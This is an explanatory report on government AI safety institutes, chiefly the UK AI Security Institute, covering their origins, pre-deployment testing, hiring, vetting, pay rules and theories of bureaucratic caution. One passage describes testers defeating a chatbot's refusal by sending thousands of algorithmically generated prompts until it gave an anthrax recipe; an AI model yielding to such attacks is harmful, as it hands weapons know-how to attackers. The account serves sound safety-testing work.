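# How government procedures and institutional design affect AI safety institutions

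## What are AI safety institutions, and what do they need to be able to do?

An AI safety institution is a public body whose job is to test advanced AI systems, research their risks or enforce rules on them. Governments have set up or designated more than a dozen since 2023. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute), a much smaller center inside the US Commerce Department (the US center), and the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law. These institutions focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time of their release. Private companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, so a government that wants to know what a new model can do has to find out from the company or run its own tests.

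### Where they came from

Britain was the first country to act, announcing a taskforce on the most advanced AI models in April 2023, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted a summit of world leaders on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) traces the idea to a 2023 meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating faster than they had expected.

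In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the new body the mission of minimizing surprise from rapid advances in AI. The department wanted a public body to do this for two main reasons. Companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only governments hold.

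The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together because all were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Later that year, ten members, including the EU, Kenya and Singapore, founded an international network of such institutes.

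Two of the names have since changed. In February 2025 the British technology secretary renamed his institute the AI Security Institute, and he told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks (Kyle, 2025). The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

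### Testing bodies and regulators

Unlike a testing body, a regulator can demand information, set binding conditions and punish companies that break them. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded the UK institute, it stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not label any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The institute's evaluations have no pass mark. The European AI Office does some of the same testing but also regulates the EU's AI market, which gives it a mandate that Araujo and colleagues called much broader and stronger.

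The difference between voluntary cooperation and legal powers matters most when a tester and a company disagree. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from a public institution's. The committee listed gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to obtain models, a duty on companies to report incidents and a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

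### The work, task by task

The first task is to get access to a model before its developer releases it. Testing at this stage, known as pre-deployment testing, gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. Companies give the UK institute their models under voluntary agreements, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as dependent on the companies' goodwill. A testing body therefore needs the rest of government to provide either a law that compels access or ministers and diplomats who can keep companies and their home governments willing to cooperate. Relying on goodwill also has a drawback. Araujo and colleagues reported that critics worry close relations with industry, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality.

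Governments compete with AI companies for most of the testers they want to hire. The New York Times reported that staff below the senior leadership of the UK institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there. To compete, the institute needs money for salaries and permission to hire quickly. It also needs security clearances for staff who will handle secret material.

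AI safety institutes need computing power to test models well. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack simulations, models could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in a single attempt, and the strongest model was still improving at that limit. A tester limited to short runs will therefore underestimate what a model can do. The institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing capacity among its resources. It also needs secure systems, because an unreleased model is a commercial secret and the material for testing it on weapons questions may be a state secret.

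The 2023 founding paper set out four areas for testing: misuse by malicious people, harm to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control over the system. Testers often attack the safeguards. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a step-by-step recipe. Judging whether such a recipe would work requires specialists in defense and intelligence, so the testers need other agencies to lend staff and share knowledge.

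After that the body has to tell those who can act. With developers this can happen quickly. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the model's release in 2025. Ministers need to know where the technology is heading. In November 2026 the institute wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though it said it was highly uncertain. The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that Burnham read the conclusion out to a committee of Parliament. A testing body needs a direct route to ministers for such warnings, and whoever receives them needs the authority to respond.

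Last, an AI safety institution publishes its findings. The UK institute releases evaluations and testing tools but shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers too. Someone has to decide what to publish, and if several offices must agree, the findings may appear too late for the people who could have used them.

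### Six days in April

AI safety institutions have little time to do this work, as became clear in spring 2026. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to a few partners because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK institute, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its findings six days later.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks; before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it,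 succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Security experts still cited the results widely, when the only other detailed account came from the company selling the model.

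The evaluation probably took longer than six days, since the institute may well have started before the announcement. Anthropic wrote in the safety document it released with the model that it had given outside groups, including government organizations, access for testing and had used their results in its own risk assessment. But Anthropic's own staff only began using the first early version on February 24, so the whole evaluation took at most about seven weeks.

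Hiring and vetting one civil servant can take longer than that. *Civil service workforce* (National Audit Office, 2023) found that British departments took an average of 100 calendar days from advertising a post to completing basic checks. Security vetting added 59 days for the middle level of clearance and 171 for the highest, in the five departments that had usable figures. Hiring a tester who needs the middle level would therefore take about five months. Hiring seems to have become faster since. *Civil Servants* (Gould, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gave median times of 25 to 69 days across the main departments for posts below the senior grades. Even in the fastest of those departments, the same vetting would bring the total to twelve weeks, which is longer than the longest estimate of the time available for Mythos.

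The Civil Service Commission, which polices fair competition for civil service jobs, noted in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that AI specialists normally start work one week after applying. It agreed to let the institute fill some posts outside the normal process. Large purchases can also cause delays, because a department usually has to get a business case, a formal justification of the spending, approved before it can sign a contract. A testing body needs its staff, computers and agreement with the company in place before a model arrives, so it has to get approvals for them before anyone knows which model will need testing.

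### What can hold a body back

When an institution falls short, people tend to blame "bureaucracy". That can refer to at least four different problems, and they have different remedies.

Procedure is the set of rules on how an agency must reach or record a decision, as distinct from what it may decide. For example, an agency that must fill posts by open competition may have the money and authority to hire someone and still have to wait. The remedy is a simpler rule or an exemption (formal permission to depart from the rule), such as the one the Commission gave the UK institute.

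The US center is also short of money, which is easier to see than procedural constraints. The Associated Press, in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), put the center's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget. Exempting the center from hiring rules would not give it more money for salaries.

AI safety institutions also need the legal power to demand access to models. Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5.1, on September 1, 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. TNW, in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, relayed a Financial Times report that this had never happened before with a major model. The institute had staff and computers ready, but it had no right to demand the model, so faster hiring or a larger budget would have made no difference.

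Politics covers what elected leaders, at home or abroad, want the body to do or will let it do. Later that September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US authorities judged the models secure. The policy changed in October, and British ministers had lobbied for the change, according to a Bloomberg account carried by NDTV Profit in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Neither the loss of access nor its return depended on a British rule. In The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident about access to the latest models but "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

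A useful check is to ask whether a rule, a budget, a statute or a leader's mind would have to change. A pay ceiling is closer to a problem of procedure than of money, because a bigger budget would not lift it and someone with authority over pay would have to approve an exception. The case of Mythos 5.1 is harder to classify. Anthropic gave no public reason for its decision, and OpenAI had let the institute test its GPT-6 Astra at around the same time, so it is unclear how much was American policy and how much was one company's choice. A British law might not have settled the matter. A power to demand models works only on companies with something to lose in Britain, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that most developers of the leading models have their headquarters outside the UK's jurisdiction.

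### The forms a body can take

The simplest form is a unit inside a government department, such as the UK institute or the US center. Its staff are ordinary government employees, and the department's rules on hiring and spending apply unless someone grants an exemption. In return, the unit is close to ministers and can draw on their authority. The government can also change it easily. Kyle announced the UK institute's new name at a conference in Munich. In July 2026 a new prime minister moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government, as part of a reorganization (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*).

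An arm's-length body has its own leadership, and no minister's department runs it day to day. These bodies vary considerably in how much freedom they have. In Britain, an executive agency manages its own operations, but its employees are still civil servants. A non-departmental public body is more independent, and the National Audit Office does not count its employees as civil servants. Turning a unit into an executive agency would therefore do little to free it from civil service hiring rules, whereas making it a non-departmental public body could exempt it.

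A statutory regulator has duties and powers set out in law. For example, Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting and online safety, can require companies to hand over information and can fine them, and a minister cannot abolish it just by announcing the decision. Statutory regulators usually have to follow more procedure, because their decisions bind private companies. The companies can challenge those decisions in court, so the regulator has to document its reasoning in case they do.

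An institution's legal form does not always determine its powers. The European AI Office enforces a law even though it is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. A body can also have a statutory basis but no power to compel anyone. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from the technology-law society SCL, described a government promise to put the UK institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. This step, called codification, would write the institute's existence and duties into legislation, so a future minister could not end them without another law, but it would not give the institute power over a company that refused to share a model. By November 2026 the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

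Stix (2021) argued in *Foundations for the Future*, before any of these bodies existed, that new AI institutions would be difficult to change once established, so early choices would constrain later policy. This is only partly true of the UK institute. Its name and home department changed within three years with little difficulty, but its lack of legal power, which the government chose at the start, has outlasted two prime ministers.

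## Why do governments bind their own agencies, and why are officials cautious?

Most of the rules that slow a testing body down are much older than the AI models it tests. American reformers began replacing patronage with open competition for federal jobs in 1883, and in 1946 Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how US agencies make decisions. Political scientists have several explanations for why legislators impose such rules, and why officials often apply them more strictly than the legislators seem to have intended. Most of this research is about the United States, so it may only partly apply to Britain or the European Union.

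### Control from a distance

Legislatures give work to agencies because they lack the time and expertise to do it themselves. For the same reason, they struggle to tell whether an agency is doing what they wanted. They can hold hearings and demand reports, but close monitoring takes a lot of resources. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that procedure is a substitute that takes fewer. Wikisum's *Administrative procedures as instruments of political control*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, quotes their hypothesis that much of administrative law exists to help elected politicians "retain control of policymaking".

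Suppose a statute requires an agency to publish a proposal and collect comments before it acts. The companies or campaigners who would lose from the proposal hear about it early and complain to their representatives, so politicians learn of the trouble without having to look for it. If the agency goes ahead anyway, those groups can sue, in which case they and the courts bear much of the cost of enforcement. An agency that expects this will often soften or drop the proposal before any politician intervenes.

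Deciding who gets a hearing therefore also influences policy. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent work, repeats a legislator's old warning that whoever writes the procedure will beat whoever writes the substance.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. When Medicare, the US health program for older people, overhauled its payments to physicians, the agency in charge listened more to the physicians who stood to lose than to those the reform was meant to help, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Wiseman and Wright (2018) argue that procedure no longer gives Congress enough control because two Supreme Court decisions of the 1980s, *State Farm* and *Chevron*, made it less effective. The Court overturned *Chevron* in 2024, so part of their argument may no longer hold.

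### Agencies that opponents help to design

Wikisum's *The politics of structural choice* records that Terry Moe, another political scientist, disagreed with McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. He thought that political compromise and uncertainty about who will hold power next do the most to shape agencies. In a 1989 chapter quoted in Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, he wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

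In Moe's explanation, an interest group that wants a new agency usually has to compromise with the groups that oppose it, and the opponents use the negotiation to weaken the agency. They ask for procedures that let them present evidence, appeal and delay. They also want the agency to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences, and they want politicians to be able to interfere.

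The winning side adds constraints of its own because its members know they may lose power at the next election and want to protect the agency from their successors. They might write a detailed mandate, limit the number of political appointees or move disputes into the courts. These measures make the agency harder to capture but also harder to run. Presidents, who want to control the whole bureaucracy, then add more constraints. Moe's example of the full process is the US workplace safety agency. Labor unions burdened it with awkward provisions meant to force it to act, and business groups secured a fragmented structure.

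This theory fits an agency created by legislation better than it fits the UK institute, which ministers set up without a statute. Opponents had no bill to amend, so they could not write special delays into the institute's design. On Moe's reasoning, putting the institute into statute would have a drawback that supporters may overlook, since a bill would give companies and skeptical politicians a formal opportunity to shape the institute. The danger is probably smaller in Britain than in the United States, because a British government with a majority can usually pass its own version of a bill.

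### Why managers watch the rules

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson compared managers in public agencies with those in private firms. A firm's manager can generally keep its profits, choose its suppliers and staff, and decide what to produce. In government, legislators and other outsiders control much of this. Wilson argued that public managers therefore pay more attention to their constraints than to their goals. Results are often uncertain, slow to arrive and disputed. It is hard to say, for example, what would prove that the UK institute had minimized surprise. But anyone can quickly check whether a manager followed the hiring rules.

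Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the nonprofit Code for America, wrote in a 2023 essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that American officials answer to two systems of accountability. Politicians hold them responsible for outcomes, while inspectors and auditors check whether they followed procedure. After the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, congressional committees held ten hearings in one month of 2013. Pahlka argues that procedure still matters more to career officials, because legislators cannot fire them or block their promotions, but a finding that they broke procedure can lead to both.

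*Don't Blame the Bureaucracy!* traces much of the poor performance of American agencies to outside causes, including interest-group politics, too many complex assignments and higher standards than private firms face. Public employees are therefore not simply timid.

### The arithmetic of blame

Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. He listed strategies politicians use to avoid blame, such as scapegoating, leaving unpopular decisions to others and keeping awkward questions off the agenda. Politicians will even give up discretion that could have brought them credit. Christopher Hood extended the idea to officials in *The Blame Game* (2011). One tactic he described is following a fixed protocol so that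 nobody can fault the official's own judgment.

A simple model shows how much caution this can produce. Suppose an official must approve or refuse a proposal. If she approves it and it goes well, she gets credit worth *g*. If it goes badly, she gets blame worth *b*. Refusing brings neither. If *p* is the chance of success, approval is worth *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *b* to her, and this is positive only when

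*p* > *b* / (*g* + *b*).

An official who gives blame and credit equal weight approves any proposal with a better than 50% chance of success. If blame weighs nine times as much as credit, she approves only those with a better than 90% chance. Suppose the public would gain as much from a success as it would lose from a failure. It would want every proposal above 50% to go ahead, so it would be worse off when she refused those between 50% and 90%, even though her estimates of the odds were right.

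The problem grows when several people have to agree. If three officials have thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90%, only proposals above 90% get through. In *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, an account of a year spent working on AI policy in the British government, Westgarth says large spending proposals can need approval from about nine people or bodies. Westgarth regards sequential approvals as a way to spread risk across many small decisions. This could lower the thresholds by reducing the blame each official expects, but it also makes it hard to identify who is responsible. When Westgarth asked officials whether they would call for changes at the top of a failing organization, they said that was a political decision, while the political team said it would wait for officials to recommend it.

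The ratio of nine to one is only an illustration, but there is evidence that blame outweighs credit. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan in which performance data made elected officials hold bureaucrats more responsible for results only when the results were poor. In experiments by Munis and Ashton, voters were quicker to punish politicians for bad behavior than to reward them for good behavior, especially if the politician belonged to the other party. However, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. Avoiding blame may therefore be a poor strategy even for the person doing it, although a mid-level finance official can't go on television and look like a leader the way a governor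 can.

The model leaves out that many officials care about their agency's mission and will take personal risks for it. Officials can also do things other than approve or refuse, such as asking for more evidence or running a small trial. Following procedure can also change how much blame they face. If a completed checklist cuts the blame for a failure from nine to three, the official's threshold for approval falls from 90% to 75%. Abolishing the checklist without otherwise reducing the blame could therefore lead cautious officials to approve fewer proposals.

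The most important omission is blame for failing to act. Suppose an official who rejects a proposal that would have succeeded gets blame worth *c*. The threshold then becomes *b* / (*g* + *b* + *c*). If *g* is 1 and *b* is 9, adding a *c* of 5 lowers the threshold from 90% to 60%. Whether officials are too cautious therefore depends heavily on whether anyone notices the good proposals they reject.

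### How rules pile up and harden

Herbert Kaufman argued in *Red Tape* (1977) that there is so much procedure, even though almost everyone complains about it, because people demand it. Some want government to protect them from a particular harm, and others want protection from government officials, who might be corrupt, careless or unfair. A rule that one person considers red tape often protects someone else, so each rule has defenders when someone proposes to remove it.

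Distrust of officials has a long history in the United States. McCubbins describes how Thomas Jefferson's followers wanted Congress to write specific statutes that left administrators as little discretion as possible. Howard (2021), in *From Progressivism to Paralysis*, dates the modern growth of rules to the 1960s, when a loss of public trust led legislators to prescribe both agencies' goals and how they must pursue them. Barry Lam, in a book excerpted in Econlib's *Fewer Rules, Better People*, argues that citizens push for precise rules more than enforcers do, and that there is far more pressure to remove discretion than to grant it.

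Rules can also become stricter without anyone rewriting them. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) describes a process in which each layer of a hierarchy applies a flexible law more strictly than the layer above it. In one example, an American law on information security offers about 300 controls for protecting software. Teams are supposed to choose the controls that suit their system, but officials routinely make them implement all 300, which can add months or years to a project and takes time away from testing the software. Most of the people who must sign off cannot judge which controls matter, and they know that a skipped control will look like negligence if something goes wrong.

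In the Niskanen Center essay, Pahlka traced a similar case through each layer of rules. A contractor's engineers were writing software for GPS satellites and knew that a simple standard method would work, but their contract required a complicated component that made the data arrive too late to be useful. The contract followed an Air Force policy, which followed a Defense Department policy, which followed a 434-page federal document from 1999. That document mentioned the component five times, always in charts or diagrams, and never required it. The law behind the document had only required agencies to have a plan for their technology.

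The model of blame explains this quite well. An official is safer treating a suggestion as a requirement, because only the opposite mistake exposes her to blame. This can happen without bad intentions, and according to Pahlka most of those involved were trying hard to do what their superiors wanted. Over time, people may forget where a rule came from. In UX Magazine's *Friction Is the Feature*, Pahlka gives the example of the roughly 60,000 fax machines at the US tax agency, which almost certainly no law requires. She calls such perceived rules "folk law".

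Pahlka's examples show that the cascade happens, but she chose them because they were striking, so they don't show how common it is. Some of the rigidity also has a better justification than fear, because the companies and citizens who deal with an agency want it to treat them all alike and behave predictably. If officials make an exception for one, the others will complain.

### Is the procedure worth its cost?

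Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known recent case against American administrative procedure. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) mainly addresses lawyers' claims that procedure gives agencies legitimacy and stops private interests from capturing them. Bagley accepts that procedure has benefits but thinks lawyers have neglected its costs. He treats the choice of rules as an "optimization problem" in which efficiency, legal rights and public accountability all count.

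Each procedure takes staff time and causes delay, because busy managers have to attend to it. Delay gives opponents time to organize, and the leadership may change before the agency finishes. About one in three legal challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, so agencies spend effort protecting themselves against lawsuits. They face almost no legal risk if they do nothing. Bagley concludes that the system favors inaction, and lists AI among the new risks to which such a government will respond too slowly.

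On legitimacy, Bagley points to institutions that escape much of this procedure and are still trusted. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without inviting public comment, and in a 2018 poll 63% of Americans viewed it favorably and 19% unfavorably. The armed forces are exempt from many of the usual rules, and public confidence in them is consistently high. On capture, he argues that businesses make the most of opportunities to participate because they can afford to. Before the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed one set of rules, industry groups had 170 times as many contacts with it as public interest groups did. Bagley collected 106 reported court challenges to agency rules from 2015 and 2016. Regulated businesses or their trade associations brought 66 of them, and public interest groups took part in 30.

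Defenders of procedure can reply that Bagley concentrates on large rules and large companies, while procedure matters most to a person or small firm about to lose something, such as a benefit or a license. Procedure lets them see the case against them and answer it, even if no politician takes an interest. *Regulatory Pluralism Empirical Analysis* (2023) makes this argument for small businesses, which cannot afford expert lawyers and so gain when an agency must follow fair procedures without being asked. Louis Jaffe, a legal scholar whom Bagley quotes, went further and called the possibility of court review a necessary condition of legitimate administrative power.

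Procedure also protects the public service from politicians. Open competition for jobs was a response to patronage, and Pahlka, who strongly criticizes how agencies now hire, still calls countering patronage the right objective. The American Constitution Society's *Rethinking Admin Law From APA to Z* (2019) describes the Administrative Procedure Act as a strong tool against undue special influence and suggests strengthening it. Bagley himself notes that in the first years of the Trump administration, courts repeatedly stopped agencies from suspending earlier rules without following the required steps.

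Bagley's trusted institutions may have received their exemptions because people already trusted them. If so, their popularity is weak evidence of what would happen if other agencies had the same freedom. His example of the police, who also work under few administrative rules, may even support the other side. In a 2017 poll, 57% of Americans had high confidence in the police, but Bagley acknowledges that their legitimacy is in question in minority communities, where they use much of their discretion. He also writes that there is no good evidence on the effects of most procedures, which should make both him and his opponents less confident.

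Defenders of procedure rarely show that a particular rule produces the trust they claim for it. Wallach (2016), in *The administrative state's legitimacy crisis*, suggests that people may accept a government because it performs well or because they feel that it is theirs, and doubts that either reason was convincing most citizens. Procedure could strengthen the feeling that the government is theirs while making it perform worse. Distrust of American agencies persists after decades of added procedure, so procedure has not cured it, although nobody knows how much distrust there would have been otherwise.

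Kovacs (2019) argues in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law* that binding procedure should come from the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, and notes that Bagley does not say where it should come from. The text is quite short, and by Bagley's account courts later added many of the heavier obligations, such as the duty to respond publicly to every important comment. Following the text would keep the basic protections and remove some of the burden, but it would not change spending approvals or hiring rules, which have other sources.

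For AI safety institutions, the case for procedure depends on the rules at issue. Much of Bagley's criticism concerns bodies that make binding rules for companies, as the European AI Office does. The case for a fair hearing is strong there, because the companies stand to lose money and legal rights. The UK institute cannot bind anyone, and its main procedural burdens concern staff and spending, where decisions such as buying computing time do not call for a hearing. The argument about patronage is more relevant to the institute, since it recruits from a small field in which many candidates have worked for the companies it tests. Open competition is one way to show that it did not choose people for their connections. Scrutiny can also be useful even when it is annoying. Westgarth complains about months of legal and commercial questions over one AI project, but concedes that some of them improved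 how it was run.

### When the danger is the thing officials miss

One might expect safety work to make officials less cautious about procedure, because doing nothing could be so harmful. Governments do get blamed for dangers they missed. *A Cascade of Breakdowns* includes the September 11 attacks and the slow response to Hurricane Katrina among its examples of American government failure. It also describes warnings about the Islamic State that moved through the intelligence agencies without getting the president's attention.

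But this kind of blame comes late and is hard to trace to one decision. If an official approves an unusual contract for computing time and it goes wrong, an auditor will find her signature on it. If she refuses, and testers later miss a dangerous ability in a model that causes a disaster, an inquiry would have to connect the disaster to the missed test, the missed test to the shortage of computers, and the shortage to her refusal, perhaps years after she has changed jobs.

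Suppose the blame for the disaster is 20 times the credit for a successful contract, and the blame for a bad contract is still nine times the credit. If she were certain to be blamed for the disaster, her threshold would fall to 30%. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone will trace the disaster to her, the expected blame is only 1 and her threshold is about 82%, so the size of the danger hardly changes her behavior.

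The testers' institute puts its name on the evaluation, so if they report that a model seems safe and the model then causes serious harm, the institute is easy to blame. A mistaken warning could also damage its credibility and its relations with the company, but the institute can protect itself by including some uncertainty in the wording. Blame avoidance may therefore make testers too ready to warn, while making the officials who approve their staff and computers too slow to act.

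## How do hiring and pay rules affect who works there?

The main rule on whom the UK institute can hire is in the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, which requires departments to select new civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition".

The Civil Service Commission treats an appointment as lawful only if it meets the requirements of merit, fairness and openness. Merit means the department must choose the best available person, judged against criteria it has published for the role. Fairness means assessing every candidate objectively and in the same way. Openness means advertising the job to the public. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, a panel of at least two people must also rank the acceptable candidates in order of merit.

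### Where an ordinary competition loses specialists

The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advert *Research Scientist, AISI* shows the ordinary hiring route. It listed every criterion for the interviews, and recruiters decided whom to interview by comparing each applicant's CV and personal statement with the essential criteria. This is fair to applicants because they all know what the panel wants. But applicants get no credit for an unusual skill that nobody thought to list, and a recruiter without technical training can more easily check whether a statement covers each criterion than whether the research behind it is good.

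Peter Wallich, a former AI risk adviser at the institute, suggests in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rare technical talent can be harder to spot with standard panel assessments and name-blind recruitment, which hides candidates' names from the people sifting applications. This is plausible. In a small research field, recruiters can use a name to find papers, code and colleagues who can judge the work. Without it, they have only the candidate's own description. A panel that asks everyone the same questions can compare the answers fairly, but has little room to explore what one candidate does unusually well.

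Outsiders may also do worse because they don't know what civil service panels look for. The Civil Service Commission (2025) found that 74% of people appointed through the senior competitions it chaired were already civil servants, up from 65% a year earlier. Most of these jobs were at director level. The insiders may have been the best candidates, so the figure does not prove bias, but it suggests that advertising jobs publicly is not enough to bring in many outsiders.

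The 2010 Act does not mention name-blind sifting or prescribe a style of interview. The AI Security Institute says on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that applicants for non-technical jobs need not use the "STAR" format (situation, task, action, result), although the interviews still follow civil service requirements. For technical jobs, it sets one or two skills tests and adapts the process to the role. Some of the rigidity that puts specialists off is therefore custom, like the "folk law" that Pahlka describes in American agencies, and managers can change it without an exemption.

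Nationality rules also vary by hiring route. The 2026 advert was open mainly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans, and the department could not sponsor visas for it. But according to the careers page, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and can sponsor visas. An American researcher could therefore be eligible for one research post but not another.

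### Security clearance

A candidate selected for a job may still fail the vetting. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, was open in principle to people of any nationality, but the person appointed had to pass a Security Check, the middle level of clearance, and then Developed Vetting, the highest. Applicants for the Security Check should normally have lived in Britain for five years, and Developed Vetting typically requires about ten. The careers page gives a lower figure of two years or more for the Security Check, so the institute may have some flexibility there.

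These rules exclude many of the people the institute most wants. Someone who has spent ten years at AI companies in San Francisco could meet the nationality rule, pass every technical test and still be unable to take the job. A higher salary or a faster hiring process would not help.

Residence rules also limit what people can do after they join. The institute does not require vetting for every job, so it can hire recent arrivals for unclassified research. But Wallich pointed out that experts who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share their knowledge in classified settings. This matters most for weapons research.

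Clearance even restricted who could run the institute's recruitment. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a spring 2026 advert that still used the institute's old name, was for a senior manager whose duties included attracting people "who would not normally be available to government". The institute considered only applicants who already held an active Security Check. People outside government rarely do, because they need an employer to sponsor them. The rule had a practical reason, since the job was temporary cover for parental leave and vetting a newcomer could have taken up much of it.

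The residence rules exist because vetting officers need records they can check, and those are harder to get from abroad. Testers who handle unreleased models and information about weapons are also obvious targets for foreign spies. The government could admit more foreign experts by accepting checks done by allied countries or by dividing projects so that fewer people need the secret parts. The security authorities would decide whether to make either change, and the Commission's recruitment rules do not cover it.

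### What the institute can pay

The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff far more than ordinary civil servants of the same grade by adding an allowance to their base salary. An older advert, *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*, offered a top package of £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance" that employees receive as normal pay. The allowance lets the department more than double a specialist's salary without raising the pay scale for everyone else.

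By August 2026 the base salary at the top level had risen by about 8%, but the allowance had fallen by the same number of pounds. The total was still £145,000. The AI Security Institute gave these figures for each level:

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
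| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance does not count toward the pension. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at Level 7. On the full salary it would be about £42,000. The advert for the ordinary competition, however, gave a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which treats the allowance as pensionable. Candidates may therefore find it hard to work out what an offer is worth.

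These are high salaries for government. A researcher at Level 6 earns more than the deputy director responsible for hiring and personnel, whose job paid between £81,000 and £117,800. AI companies pay far more. A $2 million package, of the kind many of the institute's staff turned down, is worth roughly ten times the institute's top salary. The comparison is imprecise because company packages often include shares that employees receive over several years and that may lose value.

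No likely change to the allowance would close that gap. The institute has to recruit people who will accept much less money because they care about the work, want experience in government or have already earned enough. Wallich considers its mission an advantage in hiring. A higher allowance could still matter to someone with a mortgage who would accept half of a company salary but not a tenth. Wallich also reported that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff.

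### Class Approvals

The high pay that attracts engineers can also give the Civil Service Commission a veto over appointing them without open competition. Section 12 of the 2010 Act lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. Departments can make many temporary appointments this way without asking the Commission, but according to its *Exceptions*, they need its approval in advance if the salary reaches the minimum for a director, whatever the job's grade. Civil Service World's *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications* (2026) put that minimum at £105,000 from 2026, which is also where the institute's Level 5 begins. The Commission's records list some of the institute's software engineers at director-level pay, so it evidently counts the allowance as part of the salary.

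The institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024. The institute's department made a business case, arguing mainly that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the rest of government lacked people with the necessary skills. The department was also competing for AI specialists who expected to be hired within a week. The institute and the Commission together designed a pilot of what they called Class Approvals.

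Under a Class Approval, the Commission agrees to a set number of exceptional appointments before the department knows whom it will appoint. The department can then make an offer without sending the Commission a separate case for each person. In the pilot, the Commission limited the kinds of role the institute could fill, required both technical and behavioral interviews, and at first allowed only a small number of appointments. The institute reported on how it used them, and the Commission monitored whether it kept to the conditions. As the reporting improved, the Commission raised the department's allowance, an approach it described as "earned autonomy".

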